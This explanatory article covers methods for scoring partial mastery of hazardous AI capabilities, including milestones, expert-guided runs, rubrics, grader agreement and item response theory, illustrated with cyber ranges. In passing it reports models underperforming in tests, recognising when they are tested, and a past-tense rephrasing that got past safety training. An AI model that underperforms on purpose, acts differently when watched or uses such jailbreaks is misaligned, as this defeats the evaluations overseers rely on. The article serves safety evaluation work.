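# Evaluating partial mastery of hazardous capabilities through performance on unseen tasks

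## What is partial mastery of a hazardous capability, and why measure it?

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether, and how well, an AI model can do something that could contribute to serious harm. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an overview of practice among large AI developers, lists several such capabilities: automated hacking, autonomous AI research, and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Some developers also test how well a model can deceive the people in charge of it.

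Developers run many of these tests themselves, because they have the model first and know most about how it works. Governments also test models. Britain set up its AI Security Institute in November 2023, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, count similar bodies in 10 other countries. They also point out that the British institute has no legal power to make a company share a model. It depends on voluntary agreements, which can be unreliable. For example, The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* mentions reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was over. Independent evaluators, often non-profits, do the rest of the testing.

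Test results can affect which safeguards a developer applies. Several developers have published safety frameworks with capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous skill at which a developer has said it will apply stronger safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence with contributions from over 100 experts, describes how several companies released new models with additional safeguards in 2025 after unclear test results. The companies could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. They were unsure how much a model might help, and a yes-or-no test result does little to resolve that uncertainty.

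### Where the idea came from

In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) proposed that developers, who already tested models for bias, truthfulness and toxic language, also test for extreme risks, such as harms involving tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Dangerous capability evaluations would test what a model could do, and alignment evaluations would test whether it would tend to use its abilities harmfully. They list nine dangerous capabilities, including cyber-offence, weapons acquisition, persuasion and a model's ability to copy itself to other machines. They wanted developers, outside researchers and independent auditors all to run tests, and they wanted bad results to be grounds for delaying a training run or stopping a release.

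Shevlane and colleagues' cautious rule of thumb was to treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it misbehaves by itself. This rule alone suggests a yes-or-no test, but they also asked for tests with a wide range of difficulty, ideally with a numerical score, so that researchers could follow a model's progress before it reached the danger point. That requires measuring skills the model has only partly mastered.

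### Four ways to be half-skilled

Partial mastery of a hazardous skill is competence that covers some of its steps, difficulties or conditions but not all of them. It can take different forms, which are easier to see in a harmless case. Someone learning to restore an old engine has to find the fault, strip the engine, measure the wear, machine or replace the worn parts, reassemble it and set the timing.

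She may know some of these steps and not others. Evaluators of hazardous skills think similarly about a threat pathway, the sequence of steps a given actor would have to complete to cause a given harm. Which steps a model can do matters a great deal. If the learner's neighbour can do everything except the machining, a helper who knows only machining will get his engine running, while one who knows everything else will not. The Frontier Model Forum describes "bottleneck assessments" that use this reasoning: experts identify the missing ability that holds would-be attackers back, and evaluators test the model for it. So a model that covers a sixth of a pathway could be more worrying than one that covers five sixths. Weakness in one area is also poor evidence of weakness in another. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* reports that performance varied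 greatly between areas of cyber security, so a low score in one was not enough to judge how much a model could help in others.

Partial mastery can also mean completing a whole task, but only in an easy setting. This often comes up in tests of hacking, where evaluators use cyber ranges, simulated computer networks in which a model attempts a multi-step attack. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a British range called The Last Ones, according to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). That range simulated a small, weakly defended company network, so completing it didn't show how a model would do against a well-defended one. The institute went on to build harder ranges.

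Reliability is also a separate matter. If she gets each of the six steps right nine times in ten, independently of the others, only a little over half of her engines will run. But low reliability is less reassuring when it is easy to try again. Someone who succeeds one time in ten has about a 90% chance of at least one success in 22 independent tries. Attempts usually take less time and money on a computer than in a laboratory, so the same low success rate can be less reassuring in hacking than in biology.

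An average success rate combines the difficulty of the tasks a model can solve with how reliably it solves them. According to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models could complete apprentice-level cyber tasks 50% of the time on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024. That 50% could describe a model that always solves the same half of the tasks and never solves the rest, or one that solves every task on half of its attempts. An attacker who can retry would much prefer the second model.

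Someone may succeed at a repair only because a mechanic tells her that the gasket is upside down. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026), which argues for testing models on long, messy real-world tasks, describes an AI agent that completed its task with a single avoidable manual intervention. For a hazardous skill, whether that counts as a success depends on who is using the agent. An expert could supply the missing correction, but a novice might not notice that anything was wrong.

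Some grading scales do not separate how much of a task a model completes from how much human help it needs. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026), a study of ordinary jobs, rates AI capability from 0 to 100, where 100 means that a model can perform a task end to end at a professional standard. A middling score can mean either partial completion or substantial human involvement. If the task were a step towards a weapon, the two would need separate scores, because the likely danger would come from different people in each case.

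### What a pass or a fail leaves out

Suppose the learner's teacher sets an exam that tests only whether the engine runs. In the first year, everybody fails. The teacher can't tell a student who stripped the engine, measured it correctly and slipped on the timing from one who never got the cover off, and so doesn't know that the first student is a week away from passing. If the teacher switches to a lawnmower engine, everybody passes, and the exam no longer separates a competent second-year student from a master.

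The UK's AI Security Institute spent five months building Zero Energy, a cyber range that simulates a network with stronger defences than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, the institute predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed on every attempt. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 completed runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12 of its runs.

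Pass/fail results alone would show a zero for the older model and a perfect record for the newer ones. The zero doesn't show how close the older model came to passing, if it came close at all. The perfect record hides the difference between the two Astra models. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) puts the median run of GPT-6.2 Astra at 15.4 hours and $168, and that of GPT-6 Astra at 42.6 hours and $429 per solve. The perfect record also doesn't show how much harder a network either model could have handled. The institute called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

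Evaluators call a test saturated when many models score near the top of it. To guard against this, one developer accepts a benchmark as a leading indicator only if the best models typically score below 70% on it, a rule reproduced in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

Harder tests help tell strong performances apart, and finer grading does the same for weak ones. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that invited proposals for new tests in early 2025, asked for both, though it listed fine-grained or even continuous grading as a bonus, not a requirement. It said that discrete subtasks are often useful for distinguishing low levels of performance, but that a high score should require the model to work out which subtasks are necessary and chain them together itself. This seems right, because a student who has finished five steps out of six still has an engine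 that does not run, and a generous marking scheme could make her look more capable than she is.

Open Philanthropy wanted difficult tests partly because passing an easy one doesn't establish that a model is dangerous. Easy tests can help to rule out a risk, since a model that fails an easy test of a necessary skill probably lacks the larger capability. To establish a risk, evaluators need tasks so demanding and realistic that success would be compelling evidence that a model could cause serious harm.

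### Solving the tasks, having the skill, enabling the harm

Three claims about a model need separate evidence: that it solved the tasks in a test, that it has the skill being tested, and that it would let people do harm they could not do before. People often conflate these claims when they discuss test results.

Suppose the learner has restored three engines in front of an examiner. She still may not be able to restore engines in general, because those three may be the ones in her manual, with every fault and remedy written out. The examiner can test this by giving her an engine that nobody has written up. For an AI model, the equivalent is an unseen task, one that did not appear in the model's training and cannot be solved by recalling a published solution. Shevlane and colleagues warned that test questions shared online could end up in a model's training data, and suggested that developers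 and auditors keep some tests private.

The examiner can also underestimate the learner. If he gives her only a screwdriver and an hour, she may fail mostly because she lacks tools and time. Elicitation is the use of prompting, tools, computing budget and training to bring out a model's best performance, and with too little of it a capable model can look incapable. Evaluators try different instructions, connect the model to software tools, train it further on similar problems or get around its safeguards. The AI Security Institute wrote that it had a long way to go before it could claim to reach the ceiling that a well-motivated actor might achieve. It also noted that elicitation can inflate a score when evaluators use the same tasks to coach the model and to test it.

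Even a real skill may change little in the world. The last claim depends on uplift, which is the improvement in what a person can do with an AI model over what the same person could do with other resources, usually the internet. If the neighbour could have restored his engine with library books and online videos, the learner's advice gives him no uplift, however good it is. Measuring uplift therefore requires comparing people who use a model with people who don't. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports one such comparison by the AI Security Institute, in which non-experts with AI models were almost five times more likely to write feasible protocols for a demanding virology procedure than non-experts with only the internet. A model's score on a biology exam doesn't measure this difference. Frontier models have far surpassed PhD-level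 experts on the institute's own biology questions, where the experts scored 38%, but the institute still calls such knowledge "far from sufficient" for matching the laboratory support that a PhD researcher can give.

The distinction matters in practice because developers may define their thresholds in terms of uplift. In one framework that *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes, a "High" rating in the weapons category means "meaningful uplift" to an expert's ability to develop and deliver a novel threat. Most tests produce a list of solved tasks, so someone has to argue how much uplift the list implies, and much of the disagreement about test results begins with that argument.

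Zero Energy supports some of these claims better than others. The Astra models undoubtedly solved the range, and there is good evidence that they have real hacking skill, since nobody had planted a route for them to find. That evidence is limited because a configuration error started the models further inside the network than the testers had intended, there were no human defenders, and the testers had switched off the models' safeguards. The exercise provides no evidence about uplift because, as Help Net Security notes, the institute did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre thought the results serious enough to urge organisations to act. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that he still denied they were "proof that AI can reliably compromise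 any hardened organization today".

### The evaluation gap

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the difference between a model's performance in tests before release and its performance in the real world, and they give three reasons for it. First, many tests do not measure the skill they are meant to measure. Multiple-choice questions, for example, let a model reach the right answer by shortcuts, which inflates its score. Second, experiments have found models that do worse in a test than they do elsewhere. Third, models have become more likely to recognise when they are being tested.

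Good scores also do not reliably predict behaviour in use. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which language models trained to sound warm or empathetic became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores still stayed close to those of more reliable models. People also find uses for a model, and ways around its safeguards, that no tester thought of. In one case, putting a harmful request in the past tense got past a model's safety training.

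Kapoor and colleagues argue that benchmarks can overstate or understate what a model does in deployment, because they favour tasks that are easy to specify and grade, and cheap to run.

In most fields, researchers can narrow the gap between benchmark scores and real-world performance by studying how models perform in real use. A medical study that Bengio and colleagues describe covered more than 300,000 real interactions and found unsafe or ambiguous answers from models with strong benchmark scores. Nobody can run a corresponding study for biological attacks, so evaluators have to use safer tasks that seem to need the same skills and work with experts in the field to show that those tasks are fair substitutes.

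## How is partial progress on a single task scored?

Evaluators have to decide how to score an unfinished attempt at a task. Suppose a learner mechanic finds the fault in an engine and strips it, but then measures the wear wrongly. Her examiner could give her zero because the engine doesn't run, or two marks out of six for the steps she got right. He could also give her the correct measurements and see whether she can finish, or give her hints and count them. Evaluators of AI models use all of these methods, and the same attempts can get a respectable score under one and zero under another.

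### Success from start to finish

The simplest score is the share of attempts that achieve end-to-end success, which means completing the whole task in one attempt. If a model succeeds in s attempts out of N, its estimated success rate is s/N. On average this estimate equals the true probability of success, and it doesn't depend on anyone's view of how the model should do the task. *AgentTime* (2026), a study of whether AI agents can predict how long they will take, lists the scoring rules of 18 benchmarks for agents, which are AI models that use tools and act over many steps. Eleven of the 18 define what counts as a pass.

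Estimating a success rate from repeated runs works badly when success is rare. If a model completes a task once in 400 attempts on average, an evaluator who runs it 100 times has a 78% chance of seeing no success at all. If she does see one, her estimate will be at least 1%, four or more times the true rate. She would need thousands of runs to do much better, and one run can take hours. Even a rate of 1 in 400 may matter if an attacker can easily retry.

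### Counting steps

Counting the steps a model gets right provides information even when it fails the task. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) does this for 108 harmless office and professional computer tasks, such as filing an expenses claim. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. The benchmark checks the computer's final state against an average of 27 checkpoints per task, so different routes to the same result earn the same credit.

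In the developers' June 2026 results, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, earned 54.8% of the available credit but completed only 20.6% of the tasks. The two scores can rank models differently. GPT-5.5 earned slightly more partial credit than Claude Opus 4.7 (49.5% against 48.9%) but completed fewer tasks (13.0% against 18.2%). On the longest tasks, which took more than about 163 minutes, the completion rate fell to zero for every model the developers plotted, while partial scores stayed high.

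Suppose a task has 30 steps, a model gets each one right with the same probability r, the steps are independent, and any mistake ruins the result. The model then completes the task with probability r^30, which is about 21% when r is 95% and about 55% when r is 98%. An improvement from 95% to 98% would look minor in a step count, but it more than doubles the model's chance of finishing the task.

This calculation is useful as a warning, but it doesn't convert a step count into a success rate, because real tasks break its assumptions.

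Steps are rarely equally hard, so a high average success rate can hide one step that stops nearly every attempt. If a model is 98% reliable on each of 29 steps and 8% reliable on the last, its average is 95%, but if the steps are independent, it completes the task only about 4% of the time. Under the same assumption, the chance of finishing for any given average is highest when all steps are equally reliable.

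Retries, however, raise the chance of completing the whole task. If the model notices every failed step and can repeat it once with the same chance of success, its reliability per step rises from 95% to 99.75%, and it completes the 30 steps about 93% of the time. This depends on the model noticing its failures, and the agents in *OSWorld 2.0* spent less than 7% of their effort on recovering from mistakes and repairing them. Some steps also can't be repeated after a mistake, such as when the learner machines a part too small.

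Successes can also come in clusters. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026), a mathematical study of milestone tests, gives an example in which a hidden factor decides whether every step of a run succeeds or every step fails. If every step succeeds in half of all runs, each step has a 50% success rate. For a two-step task, the independence assumption predicts that 25% of runs will finish, but the true figure is 50%. With 30 steps, the prediction would be about one in a billion, and the true figure would still be 50%.

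Many tests of hacking count steps, including the cyber ranges covered in a later section. In *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?*, Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on ten "capture the flag" challenges, which involve breaking into a practice machine to retrieve a hidden piece of text. They took their checkpoints from solutions people had published. The best model passed 35% of the checkpoints on average, yet no agent had finished any of the ten challenges in preliminary tests. The agents made most of their progress in the first 20 actions and then tended to get lost. Early checkpoints, such as identifying what software a machine runs, were easier than later ones. The researchers left out expensive models, so their results are a poor guide to what the best models could do, but a model can clearly pass a third of the checkpoints without being able to break in.

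### Recording the furthest stage

When a task's stages have a fixed order, evaluators can record the furthest stage that a model reached. For the learner, this might run from 0 (never found the fault) to 6 (set the timing and started the engine). The scale is ordinal, so its numbers rank the stages but don't measure the distance between them. Reaching stage 4 doesn't necessarily take twice as much skill as reaching stage 2, and getting from 4 to 5 may be harder than everything before it.

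Averages of these numbers are therefore easy to misread. A learner who reaches stage 3 on every engine has the same average as one who finishes half her engines and makes no progress on the others, but only the second learner can deliver a running engine. The share of attempts that reached each stage would distinguish them. Researchers can report people's progress in the same way, as in the laboratory trial described in a later section.

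The furthest stage reached also gives no information about later stages. In its analysis of individual runs, *OSWorld 2.0* labels each difficulty as handled, blocked or untested, where "untested" means that the agent never reached the difficulty, failed for an unrelated reason or took a shortcut past it. The "untested" label is useful for hazardous skills because a model that always stops at stage 2 may be very bad or very good at stage 3, and the difference matters to someone who can already do stage 2 unaided.

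### Estimating success from milestones

Evaluators can find out by starting the model at stage 3. Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind built an estimation method on this idea in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024). They first ran the whole task several times. If the model never succeeded, they divided the task into milestones, intermediate results that mark partial progress, and tested the model on each one separately.

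The method rests on an assumption that the only way to complete the task is to pass every milestone in a set order. Completing the task is then the same event as passing milestone 1, and milestone 2, and so on up to milestone n. The probability of several things all happening is the probability of the first, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on:

P(task) = P(M1) × P(M2 given M1) × … × P(Mn given all earlier milestones)

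To estimate each factor, evaluators start the model from a state where the earlier milestones are complete, run it many times and record how often it passes the next one. They then multiply the results. Unlike in the 30-step calculation, the milestones can differ in difficulty and depend on one another, because each factor is the probability of passing a milestone given that the earlier ones are complete. However, the prepared starting states must resemble those the model would reach by itself.

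Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) showed in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* that, when the assumption holds, splitting a task into milestones gives estimates with the same or lower variance, meaning that they scatter no more widely around the true value.

The team illustrated this with a task of two milestones, each with a success rate of 1/20. The overall success rate is 1/20 × 1/20 = 1/400, or 0.25%. In 100 full runs, about 95 fail at the first milestone, so only about five test the second. If an evaluator instead runs each milestone 100 times, they learn as much about the second as about the first. This takes roughly the same amount of work, since each milestone is only part of the task.

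The team simulated both procedures ten million times and found that the milestone estimates had 9.5 times lower variance. A direct calculation agrees closely. The variance of the full-run estimate is (1/400 × 399/400)/100, or about 0.000025, so its typical error is 0.5 percentage points on a true value of 0.25%. The typical error for the product of the two milestone estimates is about 0.16 percentage points. The full runs can only produce estimates in whole percentages, while the product of two milestone rates can take many values in between, such as 4% × 6% = 0.24%. In further simulations, most of the benefit came from the first few milestones, and eight worked nearly as well as sixteen.

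### How the milestone estimate goes wrong

Højmark and colleagues then tested the method on ten real tasks, mostly puzzles, arithmetic and short programming exercises. They chose tasks in which each part depended on the one before, which should favour the method. GPT-4o attempted six and the older GPT-3.5 the other four. For each task the team made 100 full runs and 100 runs per milestone, starting each later milestone from a randomly chosen run that had passed the previous one.

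They graded the full runs in two ways. Under strict grading, a run succeeded only if the agent submitted the right answer at every milestone, in order, and at the end. Under the other rule, only the final answer counted. The table gives the results as percentages, with the largest gaps first.

| Task | Milestone estimate | Upper limit of estimate | Success, strict grading | Success, final answer only |
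|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folder scavenger hunt | 39.2 | 47.7 | 46 | 79 |
| Refrigerant volumes | 55.6 | 64.9 | 58 | 91 |
| Sales spreadsheet | 76.9 | 84.4 | 73 | 95 |
| Secret Santa puzzle | 31.7 | 39.8 | 38 | 48 |
| Chained number scripts | 66.6 | 75.3 | 72 | 76 |
| Marathon pace to the Moon | 17.6 | 23.2 | 20 | 25 |
| Fibonacci arithmetic | 24.8 | 32.8 | 27 | 29 |
| Debugging a script | 36.4 | 45.2 | 30 | 40 |
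| Editing a program twice | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 | 3 |
| Repeated doubling | 95.2 | 96.6 | 96 | 96 |

Under strict grading the estimates fitted well, and the true rate fell outside the 97.5% interval on only one task. When only the final answer counted, the true rate was above the interval on seven of the ten tasks. It exceeded the limit by less than one percentage point on the number scripts and less than two on the marathon task, both well within the error of 100 runs. But the estimate was too low on all ten tasks, and on the scavenger hunt it was half the observed rate.

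The main cause is that the agents reached the answer in ways the milestones didn't allow for. In one calculation, the team expected speeds in kilometres per hour, but the model worked in marathons per hour. In another task, a step had 12 possible answers, so an agent that had failed every earlier step could still guess correctly one time in 12. Sometimes an agent solved a milestone but didn't submit it. Other tasks let an agent do the steps in a different order. For example, one of Phuong and colleagues' own tasks had a milestone for registering with a web service before one for installing software, but an agent could apparently do these in either order.

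The prepared starting states can cause errors too. On the program-editing task, the one poor fit under strict grading, only seven of 100 runs passed the first milestone, and all seven had produced poor work. Starting from that work made the second milestone unnecessarily hard. When the team started the model from a human-written solution instead, the estimate rose to 4.3%, above the true rate of 1%.

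These were small tasks and old models, but there is little reason to expect the bias to shrink as tasks get larger, since a long task usually offers more routes. The direction of the error is worrying for safety because a developer who relies on a milestone estimate will tend to underestimate what a model can do. The method is safest when a task has only one route. The team's example was another of the DeepMind tasks, setting up a Bitcoin wallet, where an agent has to download the software, then create the wallet, then generate an address.

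### What a failed attempt costs

A milestone estimate also covers only a single attempt, and someone with harmful intentions could try repeatedly. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues worked out how the risk grows over many attempts, counting each try at one milestone as an attempt. They found that the growth in risk depends heavily on whether a failure wipes out earlier progress.

In the earlier example of two milestones with success rates of 1/20, a model allowed 100 attempts has about a 21% chance of completing the task if each failure sends it back to the beginning, because it has to pass both milestones in a row. If it keeps its progress, it needs only two successes among the 100 attempts, and its chance is about 96%. In general, for a task of k milestones with a small success rate p at each and B attempts in total, the chance of completion is roughly B × p^k when failures erase all progress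 and (B × p)^k / k! when they erase none. These approximations hold only while completion is unlikely, so the figures for the example come from exact calculation.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues applied this to a published result. Phuong and colleagues had run two Gemini 1.0 models ten times from the start of each of the four milestones in a task about implementing a research paper, and every run had failed. They put the chance that one complete attempt would succeed below 1 in 2,700. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues used the same 40 failures to calculate how many attempts a campaign could include with a total risk below 1%, at 97.5% confidence. They found that it could include at least 169 attempts if failures erase all progress, but only 10 if the model keeps its progress.

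Both figures depend on the assumptions that no alternative routes exist and that the model never does better in real use than it did from the prepared states. Even so, the gap between 10 and 169 is a good reason for evaluators to state what happens after a failure. Software users can often save their progress and resume, but a spoiled laboratory culture may set someone back several weeks.

### Measuring the help a model needs

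If a model never passes a milestone, the product is zero or nearly zero, and evaluators again can't tell from the estimate how close the model came. To address this, Phuong and colleagues measured how much help the model needed. In their expert best-of-N method, the model proposes N continuations each time it has to act. The evaluators sort these from most to least probable according to the model, and an expert picks the first one that seems likely to make progress. The model then continues from there.

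Choosing option i counts as log2(i(i + 1)) bits of information from the expert. Option 1 is 1 bit, option 2 about 2.6 and option 10 about 6.8, so an expert who goes further down the list supplies more information. The formula comes from assigning option i a probability of 1/(i(i + 1)), which gives 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, adding up to 1. Evaluators convert the total number of bits into a success probability by starting at 1 and halving once for each bit.

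However, even the easiest step adds one bit. Suppose a model has fixed a program and must then print a short greeting ten times, as ten separate steps. It would almost never fail, and the expert would take the first option each time, but the ten steps would still add 10 bits and divide the estimated success rate by 1,024. Højmark and colleagues use this kind of padding to show that no formula can convert bits into probability. Adding trivial steps to an easy task can bring its total up to that of a hard task, so that the two have the same number of bits but very different success rates.

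Their experiment produced this kind of result. GPT-3.5 completed the repeated-doubling task 96% of the time, but expert best-of-N put its chance at 0.4%. That is 1/256, the value eight first choices would give, and the task has eight milestones. For the program-editing task, which the same model got right 3% of the time, the estimate was 0.8%. The estimate was therefore twice as high for a task the model nearly always failed as for one it nearly always solved. The team made only three expert-guided runs per task. However, they left failed runs out of the average, which should have raised the estimates, and the estimates were still too low on every task.

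The team also tried having the expert count what fraction of the proposed continuations would make progress, then continue from the best one. A trivial step then scores close to 100% and barely lowers the overall score. This method gave 98% for repeated doubling, which is much closer to the true value, but only 24% for the refrigerant task, where the model's final answer was right 91% of the time. The refrigerant score was too low because the method treats every continuation the expert rejects as a dead end, while a model that can correct its own mistakes will often recover from a poor choice.

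A record of help is informative even if nobody turns it into a probability, because it shows where the model got stuck and what a person had to know to help it continue. But the record depends on which expert was watching, so other evaluators may struggle to reproduce it.

### Marking with a rubric

Some tasks end in a plan or a piece of advice, so there is no concrete outcome to check, such as a captured flag or a started engine. For these tasks, experts write a rubric, a list of criteria with points for each. *M⋆* (2026), a paper on memory systems for agents, gives the scoring formula for two well-known rubric tests, HealthBench for medical answers and PRBench for professional reasoning. A grader adds up the points for every criterion the answer meets, including negative points for faults, and divides by the total positive points available. Scores below 0 become 0 and scores above 1 become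 1.

A partial score depends on how the rubric groups and weights its criteria. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026), a benchmark in which web agents gather information and present it, defines four scores for the same run. For example, a task might have one checkpoint with two steps and another with eight, and an agent might get both steps right in the first and four in the second. Its score for complete success is 0. Its score for fully passed checkpoints is 50%, because it passed one of the two. Averaging the fractions for each checkpoint (100% and 50%) gives 75%. Counting all ten steps equally gives 60%, because the large checkpoint then has four times the weight of the small one.

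None of these weightings is neutral. *MyPCBench* (2026), a test of agents on a simulated personal computer, weights the criteria in most of its tasks unequally to reflect their importance, and separately reports the share of tasks that earn full marks. For a hazardous skill, it is natural to weight each step by how much it holds back a would-be attacker. An evaluator who gives one mark per step assumes that all the steps matter equally, which is probably false.

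Critical errors are harder to score. Suppose an answer earns 45 of 50 points but contains one fault worth minus 10. It scores 70% even if the fault makes the whole plan unworkable. *PPT-Eval* (2026), a test of agents on PowerPoint tasks, describes a stricter rule from an earlier benchmark, which gives a zero if the agent fails any critical item and otherwise averages the remaining items. *PPT-Eval* found that this rule often gave no credit for meaningful progress, and replaced it with a formula in which critical items still count heavily but failing one doesn't always cancel the credit for the rest.

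For dangerous capabilities, the right scoring rule depends on who is using the model. If an answer is 90% correct but contains a critical error, zero is a fair score when the user is a novice, but an expert could correct the error and use the rest. Evaluators can report scores with and without the critical-error rule, and name the error.

A rubric can also reward the wrong thing. *OSWorld 2.0* describes a task that asks for the shortest walking route. If the marking program checks only the points along the way, an agent could earn full credit for a driving route. The developers searched for such loopholes, and also for cases where a correct answer loses marks over harmless differences in formatting. Rubrics that follow one published solution have the same weakness as milestones. Al-Kaswan and colleagues warn that a write-up may leave out steps or describe only one of several routes, although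 they saw no alternative routes in the runs they checked by hand.

### Whether graders agree

Two graders who apply the same rubric may still give different marks. Researchers often measure their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Al-Kaswan and colleagues had pairs of human raters mark 60 runs of their hacking challenges and found a high average kappa of 0.78. Marking a single run took several hours at first, and close to an hour even with practice.

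They then had language models do the scoring, one to summarise the record of each run and one to mark the summary. The best pair took minutes and reached a kappa of 0.72 with the human raters, nearly as good as the humans' agreement with each other. But agreement depended strongly on the summary. When one of the models wrote the summaries, agreement was worse than chance whichever model did the marking, presumably because the summaries had lost or distorted the evidence.

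A grader's accuracy also depends on how it views the run. *iOSWorld* (2026), a test of phone agents, compared a model that judged the full run with one that judged each screenshot separately and gave credit if any screenshot seemed to meet the criterion. The full-run grader agreed with humans at a kappa of 0.77, and the screenshot grader at 0.51 to 0.61. The screenshot grader also scored too high, averaging 0.83 where humans averaged 0.70. Taking the best of many judgements would be expected to inflate scores in this way. A grader with a 2% chance of wrongly giving credit for each screenshot would do so at least once in 50 screenshots about 64% of the time, if its errors were independent.

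Overly strict graders distort the top of the scale. If a grader wrongly fails 2% of correct checkpoints, a perfect run with 27 checkpoints has only about a 58% chance of full marks, though its partial score would barely change. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, cite real grading faults with similar effects. A scoring bug led testers to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16% on one benchmark, and overly strict answer ranges lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by 17% on another. They recommend that evaluators keep the grader's input, rubric and decision with the run's record, so that others can find such faults.

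*Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (2026) proposes a grader that can abstain on an item when the record does not contain enough evidence to mark it. This seems particularly sensible for hazardous tasks, where a missing log entry could otherwise be mistaken for a missing skill. Model graders are also weaker on the hardest tasks, because a model that can't solve a problem may not recognise a correct solution. A rare success matters most on those tasks, so evaluators will probably need human experts to mark them for some time.

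## How are results on many tasks combined into a level of skill?

Evaluators usually summarise a model's results as an average, the share of tasks it solved. An average is easy to compute and check, but it depends on which tasks the evaluators chose. Suppose Model A solves 95% of easy tasks and 5% of hard ones, while Model B solves 80% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones. Model A scores higher on a test with 80 easy tasks and 20 hard ones, by 77% to 70%, but Model B scores higher, by 40% to 23%, if the test has 20 easy tasks and 80 hard ones.

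For a hazardous skill, Model B is probably more worrying, but a test of mostly easy tasks would rank it lower. The average also shifts whenever evaluators replace tasks, which they have to do when tasks leak or become too easy. If scores fall from 60% to 45% between two versions of a test, the new version may be harder.

### Difficulty tiers and expert baselines

A simple remedy is to sort the tasks into difficulty tiers and report a score for each, as the AI Security Institute does with its apprentice-level cyber tasks. Model A then scores 95% on the easy tasks and 5% on the hard ones, and Model B scores 80% and 30%, regardless of how many tasks of each kind the test contains. But someone has to assign each task to a tier, and people and models often find different tasks hard. Each tier also contains fewer tasks than the whole test, so its score is less certain.

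Evaluators also need something to compare a score with, such as an expert baseline, which is the score of qualified people on the same task. Experts scored 38% on the institute's biology questions, so a model that scored 45% would have done better than them, even though 45% looks poor on its own. The comparison is fair only if the experts had similar instructions, tools and time, and a reason to try hard.

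Some evaluators convert the comparison into a percentile. A model that outscores 19 of 20 experts is at the 95th percentile of that group. But with only 20 experts, the share of all similar experts it would outscore could plausibly be anywhere from about 76% to 99%. A percentile also gives only a rank. The model might have answered just one more question correctly than most of the experts did. On a hard enough test, it might outscore nearly all of them and still get most answers wrong.

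A model's percentile also doesn't transfer to skills outside the test. A mechanic who outscores 95% of her colleagues on a written exam has probably spent years in a workshop, so an employer can guess that she is also good with her hands. A model with the same score may have the written knowledge without the practical skill. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) makes the general point that an estimate of ability isn't automatically comparable across groups of test-takers. The test has to work the same way for each group, which is a strong assumption when the groups are people and language models.

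### Skill and difficulty on one scale

Schools have long had to compare pupils who sat different exams. Educational testers developed item response theory for this, and researchers now apply it to AI models. Its usual formula gives the probability that a particular model solves a particular task:

P(success) = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is the model's skill, b is the task's difficulty, and exp is the exponential function. The task's discrimination, a, determines how sharply the chance of success rises as skill passes difficulty. When skill equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. If a is 1, a model with skill one unit above the difficulty succeeds 73% of the time, and a model one unit below it succeeds 27% of the time. If a is 2, those chances become 88% and 12%.

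Evaluators estimate these numbers from a grid of passes and fails, with a row for each model and a column for each task. A computer searches for the values that make the grid most probable. A task that only the strongest models solve gets a high b. A task that weak models solve as often as strong ones, perhaps because it is faulty, gets a value of a near zero and has little influence on any model's skill estimate.

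This lets evaluators compare models that took different tests. Suppose Model C solves 73% of a set of tasks with difficulty −1, and Model D solves 50% of a set with difficulty 1. If a is 1 for every task, Model C's skill is 0 and Model D's is 1, so Model D is more skilled despite its lower score. The formula also predicts that Model C would solve only 27% of Model D's tasks. To put the two sets on the same scale, evaluators need some overlap, such as a few models that attempted both sets. A common scale is useful for private tests of hazardous skills because evaluators can retire a leaked task and still compare new models with older ones.

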